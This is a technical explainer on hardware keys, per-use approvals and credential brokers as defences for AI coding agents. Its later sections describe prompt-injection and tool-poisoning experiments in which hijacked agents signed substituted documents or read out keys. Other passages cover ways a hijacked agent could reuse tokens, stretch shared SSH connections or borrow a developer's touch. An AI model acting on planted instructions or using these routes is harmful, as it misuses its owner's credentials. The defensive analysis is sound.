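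NIST's *CVE-2024-45678 Detail* attributes the leak to a calculation that ECDSA requires for each signature, inverting a secret random number *k*. The time the library took to do this depended on the numbers involved, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the difference. An attacker who learns *k* for just one signature can calculate the private key from it.

The attack requires physical possession of the device, expensive equipment and considerable expertise. Yubico rated the severity moderate, at 4.9 out of 10. Newer firmware fixes the flaw, but owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so they have to replace the device to get the fix.

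An agent on the developer's laptop can't measure a security key's electromagnetic emissions. Two older flaws needed less access:

- ROCA, which researchers disclosed in October 2017, let an attacker calculate some RSA private keys from the public key alone. It affected TPMs, smart cards and some YubiKey 4 devices that used Infineon's software. Users needed updated firmware or a new device, and had to replace the weak keys.
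- TPM-Fail, disclosed in November 2019, let software recover ECDSA keys by timing how long a TPM took to sign. It affected Intel's firmware TPM and a chip from STMicroelectronics, and both companies released fixes. The attacker didn't need to touch the computer.

TPM-Fail is the attack closest to what a hijacked agent could attempt, because the attacker only had to run software and request signatures. It is a reason to install firmware updates, but an agent that can run `tpm2_unseal` or an export command doesn't need to exploit a flaw to get the secret.

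### A test for any product

A reader can tell the two kinds of gating apart, without knowing anything about the chip, by checking whether the software that requested approval then receives something it can reuse.

| Operation | What the software receives | Can it reuse this without the hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign an SSH login | A signature for one connection | No |
| Unseal data from a TPM | The data | Yes; an API key works until it expires or someone revokes it |
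| Read a keychain password | The password | Yes, until the user changes it |
| Get an `hmac-secret` or PRF output | 32 bytes | Yes, for any data encrypted with that output |
| Decrypt a file | The contents | Yes, for any credential in the file that still works |
| Export a private key | The key | Yes, until every service stops accepting it |

A service can send software a reusable secret in exchange for a signature made by secure hardware. credctl, a tool for logging in to Amazon's cloud, signs a login token with a key in the Secure Enclave and exchanges it for temporary credentials. It can print these as environment variables, and its documentation shows how to load them into the current shell. The private key never leaves the hardware, but the agent can reuse the credentials until they expire.

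A signed token may also be reusable. If a service accepts a token for five minutes, it may accept a copy during that time unless it records which tokens it has already seen. An SSH signature works only once because it covers a value unique to one connection. So a signature is safe to hand to an agent only if the service ties it to a single login or request.

A tester can check a product by approving one request, saving everything the software receives, and copying it to a second computer without the hardware. If the copy is enough to log in or read the protected data there, the approval released something reusable. If it isn't, the credential may still be reusable on the first computer, for example because the service accepts it only from that computer's network address. The tester can check for this by repeating the test on the first computer with the security key unplugged or the prompt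 refused.

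## How much does one approval authorise?

An SSH signature passes that copying test, because it works for only one login. But during that login, an agent may run a thousand commands. The amount that one approval authorises is the product of two numbers:

*actions per approval* = *signatures allowed per approval* × *actions opened by each signature*

Per-use gating allows exactly one signature per approval. It doesn't affect how many actions each signature authorises, which depends on what the service allows once it has accepted the signature. An action here is anything a service does at the agent's request, such as running a command, changing a branch or sending a payment.

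### One approval and 600 signatures

Some software lets one approval cover a period of time instead of a single signature. Apple, for example, lets apps reuse a Touch ID unlock for up to five minutes. An agent that requests two signatures a second for five minutes would get 5 × 60 × 2 = 600 signatures from one approval.

How much the agent can do with them depends on what each one opens:

| Signatures per approval | What each signature opens | Actions per approval |
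|---|---|---|
| 1 | One commit | 1 |
| 600 | One commit | 600 |
| 1 | An SSH session in which the agent runs 1,000 commands | 1,000 |
| 600 | An SSH session in which the agent runs 1,000 commands | 600,000 |

The agent has to open the sessions within the five minutes, but they can stay open after that, so it can still be running the 600,000 commands after the five minutes end. A developer who allows no reuse but uses the key to log in to servers can therefore authorise more with one touch than one who allows 600 commit signatures.

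The developer who blogs as Haacked lets Claude Code write most of his code and signs every commit with a key in Secretive, a Mac tool that keeps SSH keys in the Secure Enclave. Each commit triggers a Touch ID prompt if the user chose to require authentication when creating the key. Secretive also has an option to keep an approval active for a while, so that it can sign without another prompt. Haacked advises keeping that period short.

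When nobody is near the Mac to approve a signature, he sometimes commits without signing, and later runs a script that re-signs every commit he hasn't pushed yet. Re-signing 30 commits takes 30 prompts. A reuse window could reduce them to one, but it would also cover any other signature that a program requested with that key while the window was open.

### What a signature covers in five cases

A signature covers a particular string of bytes, and the service decides what to allow in return. The result varies a great deal between common uses of a key:

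| | What the signature covers | What it opens | When that ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Git commit** | One commit | No access; it only vouches for the commit | Never |
| **Git push over SSH** | One connection to the server | One push, or several if the connection is shared | When the connection closes |
| **SSH login** | One connection to the server | Any commands the account may run | When the connection closes |
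| **Web login** | One challenge from one website | Whatever the account may do, through a cookie or token | When the cookie or token expires or the service revokes it |
| **Payment under EU rules** | An amount and a payee | One payment, or one fixed batch | When the payment goes through |

For payments, the rules call for an "authentication code", which may be a signature but doesn't have to be.

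### Commits and pushes

Git stores a commit as a short text that contains a hash of the project's files, the hash of the previous commit, the author's name and a message. The signature covers this text. Changing a single character in any file changes the hash of the files, so the signature no longer applies to them.

The signature can't serve as an SSH login either, even if the developer uses the same key for both. Before signing, Git's SSH tools add a label that marks the data as a Git signature, and an SSH login requires a signature over different data.

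An agent could still rewrite 400 files in a single commit, and the developer would get one prompt for all of them. But the content is fixed before the developer approves it, so they can read the changes first and know that the signature covers nothing else. To publish the commit, the agent needs a separate credential for the server.

Because each commit contains the hash of the one before, a signature on the last of 30 commits also fixes the content of the other 29. A developer could therefore approve the whole series with one touch and no reuse window, although GitHub would mark only the last commit as verified.

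A push works differently. To push over SSH, Git runs `ssh`, which logs in to the server in the usual way and then starts a program there that receives the commits. The client sends the branch names only after the login, so the signature doesn't cover them. A developer who touches the key to push one small branch could be approving a push that replaces the main branch and deletes three others, if the server's rules allow it. Services such as GitHub do restrict these connections to Git operations, so the agent doesn't get a command line on the server.

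Git can sign the push itself with `git push --signed`. The client signs a certificate that lists each branch with its old and new commits, the destination, and a fresh value from the server. This signature covers exactly what the push will change. It is separate from the login, and the server has to support signed pushes.

### SSH sessions and shared connections

An SSH connection stays open until one side closes it or the network fails. It can carry several sessions at the same time. The two sides replace their encryption keys from time to time without making the user log in again.

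OpenSSH can also share one connection between separate commands. If the developer turns on the `ControlMaster` setting, the first `ssh` process creates a socket on the developer's computer. Later `ssh` commands to the same server use that socket instead of logging in again, so the developer doesn't have to touch the security key for them. Developers use this setting because it makes repeated commands much faster. Git can use the shared connection too, so twenty pushes to the same server may need only one touch.

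A second setting, `ControlPersist`, keeps the connection open after the first command has finished. If it is set to ten minutes, the connection closes after ten minutes without use. An agent that runs one command every nine minutes can keep the connection open all day.

Leaving these settings off doesn't guarantee a touch for each command. An agent that starts `ssh` itself can add the same options, and the developer still sees the usual request for a touch. OpenSSH can ask for confirmation each time a program tries to use a shared connection, but that prompt comes from ordinary software on the same computer, and the agent can leave it off.

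The server's administrator can more reliably limit what each signature allows. In the `authorized_keys` file, the `command=` option makes the server run one fixed command whenever someone logs in with a particular key, whatever command the client requested. If that command is a deployment script, the key can only be used to deploy. But over a shared connection, the agent could run the script repeatedly after a single touch, so the script may need to limit how often it runs.

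### A web login ends in a token

After a website checks a signature, it gives the browser a cookie, or an application a token, and accepts that instead of a new signature for later requests. Unless the service binds it to a key, the cookie or token is a bearer credential, and an agent that can read it has a reusable secret.

Microsoft advises organisations to protect sign-in session tokens first, because they can last for weeks or months and give a thief persistent access.

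In Microsoft's login system, one gesture can authorise access to multiple applications. Microsoft says that when a user signs in to a company PC with Windows Hello, Microsoft Entra ID returns a primary refresh token. According to Microsoft's *What is a Primary Refresh Token?*, Windows uses this token to get further tokens for applications, usually without involving the user.

An older copy of that page gives the token's lifetime as 14 days. Microsoft's documentation gave it as 90 days on 15 January 2026, according to Entra Diff's *Agent ID permission governance and Entra security guidance lead a documentation-only day* (2026), an AI-generated briefing on changes to the documentation. Entra Diff treats this as a clarification of the text, not as evidence that the lifetime changed.

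Windows also renews the token every four hours while the user is actively using the device. The 90-day limit therefore applies to how long the computer goes unused, and someone who keeps using it can work for more than 90 days after the original login. If the user signed in with Windows Hello for Business, each renewal also extends the record that they passed two-factor authentication, so applications that require two factors can keep accepting it without a new prompt.

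Entra ID accepts the primary refresh token only in requests signed with a session key, so the token is not a bearer credential. The TPM protects the session key if the computer has one, so a thief can't simply copy the key to another machine. But Windows signs these requests without anyone's approval, so a program on the user's own PC that can request an application's token from Windows may get it without a prompt. The access token that Windows gives the application is usually a bearer credential.

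Other applications hold refresh tokens themselves. By default, these last 24 hours for web applications that run entirely in the browser and 90 days for everything else, according to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*. Each use returns a new token but doesn't revoke the old one. An agent that copies a token can therefore keep using its copy while the real application uses a newer one.

Organisations can shorten how long an approval lasts. Microsoft offers a sign-in frequency policy that makes users authenticate again after a set time. With an eight-hour limit, one approval would give at most eight hours of access, but would still allow any number of actions in that time.

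### What the approver can see

Even if one approval leads to one signature and one action, the developer may not know which action they are approving. In an SSH login, the security key receives only a hash and can't show which server the login is for. Signing a Git commit has the same problem.

Haacked often works from a coffee shop on a small laptop or an iPad while Claude Code runs on his Mac at home. He has set up SSH so that the Mac forwards its signing requests to whichever device he is using. When the agent commits, he approves with Face ID on the iPad or a double-click on his watch. The forwarded request contains a hash of the commit and the label for Git, but not the changed files, so the device can't show him from the request what the agent wrote. To see that, he has to look at the changes on the Mac before approving.

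For a web login, the browser can at least name the website, but it can't list what the user or the agent will do there afterwards.

In all these cases, the approver relies on one screen to learn what they are approving, while the hardware signs data that arrives separately. If malicious software controls the screen, what it shows can differ from what the hardware signs.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a multinational group that tracks North Korea's evasion of sanctions, puts the loss at $1.46 billion and calls it the largest reported cryptocurrency theft in history.

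The money was in a Bybit wallet controlled by a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (here, Ethereum). The contract carried out a transaction only if three authorised people had signed it. They prepared and reviewed transactions on a website called Safe{Wallet} and signed them with Ledger hardware wallets, which keep the private key inside the device and ask the owner to approve each signature. Each transaction therefore needed three separate approvals on hardware devices, each for a single use of a key.

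The attack went as follows, according to MSMT and two technical analyses, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, and CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*:

1. In early February, the attackers got a Safe{Wallet} developer to run malicious code, probably disguised as a test for a job. This gave them session tokens for the company's Amazon cloud account.
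2. On 18 February, they placed two malicious contracts on Ethereum.
3. They used the cloud account to change the code of the Safe{Wallet} website. The new code did nothing unusual unless one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from the targeted wallet.
4. On 21 February, the signers opened what looked like a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets. The website displayed that transfer but sent a different transaction to the hardware wallets.
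5. All three people signed. Their signatures replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one of the attackers' contracts.
6. The attackers used the new program to empty the wallet.

The malicious code also hid the switch from the other signers. It saved a copy of the real transfer before requesting a signature, then restored those details alongside the false signature. Rivas and colleagues infer that the next signer also saw the routine transfer on the website. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reported from the forensic investigation that the malicious code was gone from Safe{Wallet}'s servers two minutes after the theft.

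The attackers didn't need to extract any of Bybit's private keys, and each approval produced one signature, as intended. But together the three signatures authorised a transaction that gave the attackers control of the whole wallet. They could then withdraw funds without another signature from Bybit. CertiK lists five withdrawals, the largest of 401,346 ether.

### Could the signers have noticed?

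Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. According to CertiK, he later said that he had not checked the transaction on the Ledger's screen. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an investigator from the analysis company Chainalysis also attributed the loss to signers approving without verifying the full details on the device, a practice known as blind signing.

A careful signer might still have missed the difference. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and false transactions would appear in a common software wallet and on a hardware wallet that displays individual fields. Both wallets showed long strings of digits and letters. The most important change was in the `operation` field, which went from 0 to 1. That value made Bybit's wallet run another contract's code as if it were its own, which let the attackers replace the controlling program.

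The attackers had also named the function in their contract `transfer`, so a signer who decoded the data would have found something resembling an ordinary token transfer. A 1 in the `operation` field wasn't proof of an attack either, because Bybit had knowingly signed a similar transaction on 14 January. Signers using a hardware wallet that couldn't display the fields would have had nothing useful to compare.

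Telling people to check the device is sound advice only if the device shows something they can understand. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler contract that can only send funds, which would make the messages readable. It would also reduce what one signature can authorise, because no signature could hand over the wallet. They add that a separate service could have checked the transaction against Bybit's own rules before it went through.

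Requiring several signers did not help because they all used the same website. MSMT describes a similar theft of about $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024. That theft needed three signatures from WazirX and a fourth from Liminal, WazirX's wallet provider. An investigation found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the three devices WazirX used to sign. Security researchers suspect that the signers approved a change to the contract when they meant to approve a transfer.

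### Payments tied to an amount and a payee

European law deals with this problem directly for online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out how banks and other payment companies must authenticate their customers. A chapter titled *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* contains a requirement called dynamic linking. When a customer approves an online payment:

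- the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee,
- the authentication code must be specific to that amount and that payee,
- the code that the payment company accepts must correspond to the original amount and payee.

If a customer approves a €40 payment to a bookshop and malware changes the amount to €4,000 or substitutes another account for the bookshop's, the code no longer matches and the payment company must reject the payment. The approval covers only that amount to that bookshop and doesn't give general permission to spend from the account. The regulation also requires companies to protect the information displayed to the payer, because a correct code does little to protect a customer who saw the wrong amount.

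Bybit's system met only part of this standard. Each signature was valid for only one exact transaction, but the signers didn't know what that transaction did. Showing them the amount would not have been enough, because the false transaction had an amount of zero and let the attackers move everything afterwards.

One approval can also cover a batch of payments. The code must then be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. Someone pointed out in a question to the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, that a batch might contain thousands of different account numbers. The submitter of another question argued that it was impractical to make the payer aware of every payee in a large batch.

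The number of actions authorised by one approval is a poor measure of risk unless one also knows whether those actions were fixed in advance. One approval can pay 2,000 salaries, while one touch might let an agent run 20 commands in an SSH session. The payroll approval is still narrower in one important respect, because the list exists before anyone approves it and a program can't add or replace a payee afterwards. In the SSH session, the agent can choose all 20 commands after the touch.

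The regulation lets payment companies skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, until the payments since the last strong authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the company applies. This resembles a reuse window, but it limits the number or value of actions instead of the time. A €100 limit caps the loss however fast a program acts, which a five-minute window does not do.

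The EU is revising the wider law on payments. The agreed text appeared on 26 April 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026). Finologee, a payment software company, expected the text to be officially published in the second half of the year and most of the new regulation to apply 21 months after it enters into force. On that timetable, most of it would apply from 2028.

An SSH server has nothing like dynamic linking. To tie an approval to one command, the developer's computer would have to show the command reliably, the signature would have to cover it, and the server would have to refuse any other command. Tying an approval to a payment is easier because the amount and payee describe most of what matters about it. A one-line shell command can run a script of several thousand lines, so the approver may learn very little from seeing the command. Tying the approval to the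 script's hash would stop the agent from changing the script afterwards, but someone would still have to read it first.

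## What can a hijacked agent do with a key it cannot read?

A hijacked agent can use the key for as long as it can send requests to the hardware. Suppose a developer has a signing key in a TPM, with an empty authorisation value, and asks a coding agent to fix a bug. An instruction planted in the bug report makes the agent request a signature the developer never wanted. The request comes from the right user account and refers to the right key, so the TPM signs. The TPM can't distinguish this request from one the developer wanted, because nothing in a request shows why the agent made it.

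Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and someone else gets it to use that authority for their own purpose.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler wrote the debugging output over it, and the company lost its billing information.

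Hardy blames the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file couldn't supply one for it.

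A coding agent also has the developer's authority while it works on text from other people. Hardy's compiler handled the two files in different parts of its code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model, however, receives the developer's instruction and the bug report as one text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He expects that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. He advises them to assume that an attacker can call any tool the model can call, and to limit those calls with checks that don't rely on a language model.

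### How `ssh-agent` signs for other programs

Many developers already run a program that signs on request. Suppose a developer encrypts their SSH key file with a passphrase and types the passphrase in the morning. `ssh-agent`, the helper program that makes signatures for `ssh`, then keeps the decrypted key in memory. A coding agent that opens the file finds only encrypted data, but it can connect to the `ssh-agent` socket and request signatures all day, because loaded keys don't expire by default.

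OpenBSD's *ssh-agent*, an older edition of the manual, says that the program never sends a private key over its request channel. It performs the operation itself and returns the result. The current manual, OpenSSH's *ssh-agent*, says that only the current user can access the program's socket, but warns that it is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". Most coding agents run as that same user, so a hijacked one could abuse the socket.

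Once the developer has entered the PIN, the same applies to a hardware key that `ssh-agent` reaches through PKCS #11, unless the key requires approval for each use.

Developers can also forward the socket to a remote server, so that programs there can use the keys on the developer's laptop. In *SSH agent restriction*, Miller describes a typical attack in which the user forwards the socket to a server that an attacker controls, and the attacker uses the keys to log in somewhere else without seeing them.

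To limit this, OpenSSH 8.9 added destination limits in 2022. If a developer loads a key with `ssh-add -h "deploy.example.org"`, `ssh-agent` will use it only for logins to that server. The check works as follows:

1. When `ssh` connects to a server, the server signs the connection's session identifier with its own key.
2. `ssh` passes this signature and the server's public key to `ssh-agent`, which checks the signature. This shows which server the connection leads to.
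3. `ssh` asks `ssh-agent` to sign the login message.
4. `ssh-agent` reads the session identifier and user name from the message, compares the destination with the permitted ones, and signs only if it finds a match.

This check depends on the data to be signed, so it works even if the requesting program is following an attacker's instructions. It still allows any number of logins to the permitted server, and it can't cover Git commits, because a commit signature has no destination. `ssh-agent` also checks the data to be signed when the key is a security key. By default, it refuses requests that could be website logins, so that a program on a remote server can't use a forwarded socket to log in to websites as the developer.

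A coding agent on the developer's computer may be able to bypass `ssh-agent`. If the key is on a security key, the coding agent can read the key handle from the disk and send its request straight to the device. The destination limits then don't apply, although the device still requires a touch.

### The Sambrook and Sovio experiments

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) measured how often a misled agent signs the wrong document. They gave agents tasks such as reading a contract and signing it, and planted instructions in the material the agents read. The wording of these instructions came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection.

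The experiment combined three tasks with four attacker goals to make 12 scenarios. Each scenario was run four times with each of three models, for a total of 144 trials. Two of the goals were to get a different document signed in place of the right one. The third was to get an extra document signed before the agent started its task, and the fourth was to make the agent read out a private key.

The researchers used two baselines to separate theft of the key from misuse of it. For theft, the agent had an ordinary tool for reading files, and the private key was in a file it could read. For the signing goals, the key was in a keystore that the agent could call through MCP, with no further check on its requests.

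| Attacker's goal | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read out the private key from a file** | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 36 (22.2%) |
| **Sign a substituted document** | 4 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 16 of 72 (22.2%) |
| **Sign an extra document first** | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 36 (5.6%) |

Putting the key in a keystore made theft impossible in this setup, because the agent had no key file to read. But agents still signed the substituted document in 22.2% of trials. This matches the theft rate without the keystore only by coincidence, since most of the thefts involved DeepSeek's model and most of the substitutions involved Qwen's.

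The rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen in practice. The researchers told the models to follow all instructions from users and tools without refusing, so that the results would reflect the protections around the model. They also left a fourth model, Minimax-M27, out of the totals. It followed the planted instruction in only 1 of 48 trials, and including it would reduce the overall success rate from 18% to 14%. The rate can vary even for the same model. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 14.6% here and 21.7% in an earlier run through a different provider.

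The main runs also used SoftHSMv2, a program that emulates a hardware keystore and has no resistance to tampering. Sambrook and Sovio repeated their software tests on a real TPM, but not the injection trials. Using the emulator probably made little difference to the signing results, because a real TPM would accept the same requests. But the trials did not test whether hardware can prevent someone from extracting a key.

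### Fixing the document's hash in advance

In the protected runs, a checking program stood between the agent and the keystore. Before the agent started, the operator calculated the SHA-256 hash of the document to be signed and registered it with this program. The agent had no access to the function that registers hashes. When the agent asked for a signature on a document *m*, the program passed the request to the keystore only if

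SHA-256(*m*) = *h*

where *h* is the registered hash. A substituted document has a different hash, so the program rejects it, in less than a millisecond and without consulting a model. Planted text can change what the agent asks for, but it can't change *h*, because the operator fixed *h* before the agent read anything.

With this protection, none of the 144 attempts succeeded. The hash check applied to the 108 attempts that aimed to get something signed, and in the other 36 the agent had no key file to read. Most of the 108 would probably have failed anyway, since 90 of them failed without the check. The check's design is stronger evidence than these results, because an attacker would need a different document with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody has published a way to find one.

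The check also worked against tool poisoning, in which a malicious MCP server puts instructions into the descriptions of its tools. Kim and colleagues list this as a separate kind of attack. Without the check, gpt-oss-120b signed the wrong document in all nine trials and DeepSeek's model in eight of nine, while Qwen's never did. With the check, no model signed it. The protections also didn't block ordinary work in a small test, where all ten of the models' attempts at legitimate tasks went through.

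The check protects a key only if every request to use the key passes through it. Sambrook and Sovio warn that if OpenSSH can use the same key on a computer where the agent runs shell commands, `git commit` will produce a signature without any check. They recommend separate keys for people and agents. Their prototype isn't ready for Git because it signs a summary of the commit's files and message, which Git can't verify as a commit signature.

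### When the document does not exist yet

A developer who has reviewed a patch can register its hash and let the agent apply it. But if the developer asks the agent to find a bug and fix it, there is no patch to register until the agent has read the code and written one. By then, the agent may already have read a planted instruction, and registering the patch's hash would stop only later substitutions.

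Sambrook and Sovio's system requires a person to approve any request without a registered hash. They tested this rule with poisoned tools and an open-ended instruction to process an inbox. Without the rule, gpt-oss-120b signed the attacker's document in 26 of 30 trials and DeepSeek's model signed it in all 30, while neither model signed it when the rule was in place. But no person took part in these trials. The requests timed out, which the system treated as a refusal. In the tests with legitimate tasks, the test software approved such requests automatically. The experiments show that the system stops and waits for a decision, but not how often a person would make the right one.

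The researchers also tried using a second language model as a judge to compare each request with the user's original instruction. It stopped every attack in one set of 60 trials, but none in another set of 60 where the attack was adapted to get past it. They keep the judge only because it can spare people some prompts, and don't rely on it for protection.

### What a non-exportable key still protects

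Even without a presence check, a non-exportable key limits what an attacker can do. Suppose someone hijacks an agent at 14:00, and the developer notices and shuts it down at 14:20. If the agent could read the key, the attacker may have copied it and could still sign on another computer until every service stops accepting the key, as with a stolen token. The developer's computer would have no record of those signatures.

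With a non-exportable key, the attacker has to send every request through the developer's computer. Once the developer has stopped the agent and removed anything it installed, the attacker can't get any more signatures. Requests also usually reach the hardware through a program such as `ssh-agent` or a checking program, which can log them.

Hardware is often slow, but this does little to limit an attacker. The TPM that Sambrook and Sovio tested took about 0.34 seconds per signature, so an attacker could get around 3,500 signatures in those 20 minutes.

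Google is using the same idea to protect the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* (2024) argues that if a session is tied to a device, stolen cookies lose their value and attackers have to act on the device itself. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced in April that the feature was becoming available to Windows users of Chrome 146. Malware on the user's computer can still use the session, but it can't just send the cookie to someone else for use elsewhere.

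An attacker may keep what they obtained with the key after losing access to it. A signature on a Git commit doesn't expire. An attacker who logs in to a server at 14:10 could add their own public key to the account there, then log in with it the next day. Cleaning up after a hijacked agent therefore means checking what it did on other systems, which is much easier with a reliable log. David C recommends recording the model's tool and API calls, including failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. The log should be stored where the agent can't change it.

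### How an intruder used DigiNotar's keys

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company whose signatures browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In July 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates for Google and many other names. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the official investigation for the Dutch interior ministry, found 531 of them and said there may have been more.

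DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that holds keys for servers. According to Fox-IT, an intruder who controlled a certificate server could issue a certificate only if the right key was active in the HSM, and activating a key required a smartcard.

But some keys were always active. DigiNotar's servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates at regular intervals, which required an active key. Once someone had activated a key with the card, the intruder could request signatures just as the servers' own software did, without anyone present.

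| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network with the certificate servers |
| 10 July, a Sunday | The intruder issues 283 false certificates |
| 18 July | The intruder issues another 124 |
| 19 July | A routine test reveals false certificates, and staff revoke the ones they know about |
| 20 July | The servers issue copies of the 124 certificates from 18 July |
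| 24 July | The intruder leaves the last known traces in DigiNotar's network |
| 4 August | Large-scale use of a false Google certificate begins |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes that certificate |

The attackers used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. By then, the intruder had apparently been out of DigiNotar's network for more than a week. Without access to the keys, the intruder could no longer issue certificates, but browsers still accepted the ones already issued.

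Every signature had passed through the HSM, but its logs were of no use because the device kept them only briefly and deleted them whenever it was switched off. DigiNotar hadn't followed the manufacturer's recommendation to store them on a separate server. The certificate servers kept their own logs and databases, but the intruder could alter them. Investigators found the Google certificate's serial number only in a deleted database file, which probably explains why staff hadn't revoked the certificate in July.

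The intruder seems not to have used one group of DigiNotar's keys, which were for certificates for card payments in shops. The intruder also took over the server for these keys and installed password-cracking software on it, but DigiNotar told Fox-IT that the keys' smartcard had been in a vault throughout the intrusion. Fox-IT found no sign of false certificates from these keys and no automatic signing, and concluded that the intruder couldn't have used them. That conclusion depends partly on DigiNotar's word, because the company had no records of when staff used the cards.

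Fox-IT couldn't rule out misuse of any of the other keys. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

### What a presence check adds, and when it fails

If the HSM had required a touch for each signature, an intruder working over the internet could not have signed 283 certificates on a Sunday without someone beside the device to approve each one. But DigiNotar would also have needed a person to approve every list of revoked certificates, or a separate key for signing those lists. Requiring a touch suits a developer who signs a few times a day much better than a server that signs automatically.

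If the key requires a presence check at each use, a hijacked coding agent gets no signatures while the developer is away and at most one per touch. The developer also has a chance to notice an unexpected request.

The developer is much less likely to notice an unwanted request when they are expecting a legitimate one. Miller writes that the confirmation window in `ssh-agent` is "somewhat easy to phish" if an attacker knows when the user is likely to log in, because the window can't show the destination. He thinks a touch on a FIDO key offers a little more protection but has a similar weakness.

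A coding agent often starts the login itself, so a hijacked one is well placed to misuse the developer's touch on a security key. A developer who tells the agent to push a branch expects the key to flash. The hijacked agent could use that touch to log in to a different server, and the developer might see nothing unusual except a second request for a touch when the real push begins. Even that may not make them suspicious, because people commonly assume that the first touch didn't register.

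Frequent prompts also make mistakes more likely. Sambrook and Sovio discuss approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests start approving them without looking. Their prototype does not limit how many requests it can send a person. Registering hashes in advance reduces the number of requests. If an agent signs 50 documents a day and the operator has already registered 45 of them, only five need a decision at signing, and the operator can give those more attention.

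Someone who signs important documents could combine a checking program that accepts only the registered hash with hardware that requires a touch. A touch at the wrong moment could then sign only a document that the person has already approved. For SSH logins, the agent chooses its commands after the touch, so the closest option is to limit the destinations. A mistaken touch could then give the agent access only to the permitted servers, provided that it can't bypass `ssh-agent`.

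## What can be done for services that accept only passwords or tokens?

A security key doesn't help with a service that accepts only a password or an API key, and agents use many such services. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a report by the security company Astrix, found that 53% of MCP servers relied on static keys or access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. This is the survey that Ganesan cites.

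Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories, but about 30% did not contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. The percentages appear to be shares of all those servers, because the 53% with static secrets, the 8.5% with OAuth and the 26.4% with unclear credentials add up to the 88% that need credentials. Among servers that need a credential, static secrets therefore account for about 60% and OAuth for about 10%. A language model classified the credentials from each project's README file, not its code, and Skverer says the model had difficulty telling credential types apart.

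The figures are also over a year old, and the field was growing quickly. According to Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, one directory grew from 714 servers in January 2025 to 16,098 in July. MCP's developers added OAuth to the protocol in March 2025, but that solves only part of the problem. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that a server still needs an API key if the service behind it doesn't support OAuth.

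Some remedies improve how a secret is released but still release it. Astrix's own tool fetches the key from a vault and puts it in the server's environment variables. Kovyrin, in *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents*, presents a tool with a much better approval prompt, which shows which secrets an agent is requesting and why. But the approved command still receives the values, so the user is approving the release of the secrets, not each use.

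### A broker that adds the secret

fnox's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for an open-source tool, shows how a broker can handle a GitHub token. A proxy is a program that passes on network requests.

1. The developer writes a rule that the token may go only to `api.github.com`, in one header, for certain methods and paths.
2. fnox starts the agent with a meaningless placeholder in the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` and directs its traffic through the proxy.
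3. The agent sends a request that contains the placeholder.
4. The proxy checks that it is talking to the real GitHub server and compares the request with the rule.
5. If everything matches, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the token and sends the request.
6. If the response contains the token, the proxy puts the placeholder back before the agent receives it.

If the agent prints its variables or commits them to a repository, it leaks only the placeholder.

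fnox decides by rule alone, but a broker can also ask a person. Onyx, a company that offers such a proxy, sorts actions into those it always allows, those it asks about and those it denies. If it asks, one approval can permit one request, and the agent receives only the response. This is per-use gating without a hardware key, for a token that GitHub would accept from anyone.

The broker also has the whole request, so it can show the approver that the agent is trying to delete a particular repository. A flashing security key can't show this because it receives only a hash. However, GitHub still can't tell whether anyone approved the request.

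### Keeping the agent away from the broker

The arrangement fails if the agent can read the broker's memory or choose where the secret goes.

On an ordinary laptop, the agent and the broker often run as the same user, which 1Password warns can expose the broker's memory. According to fnox, a program run by that user could also ignore the proxy, or run `fnox get` to obtain the real value. An untrusted agent therefore needs its own virtual machine or container (an isolated environment on the same computer), with the broker as its only connection to the outside.

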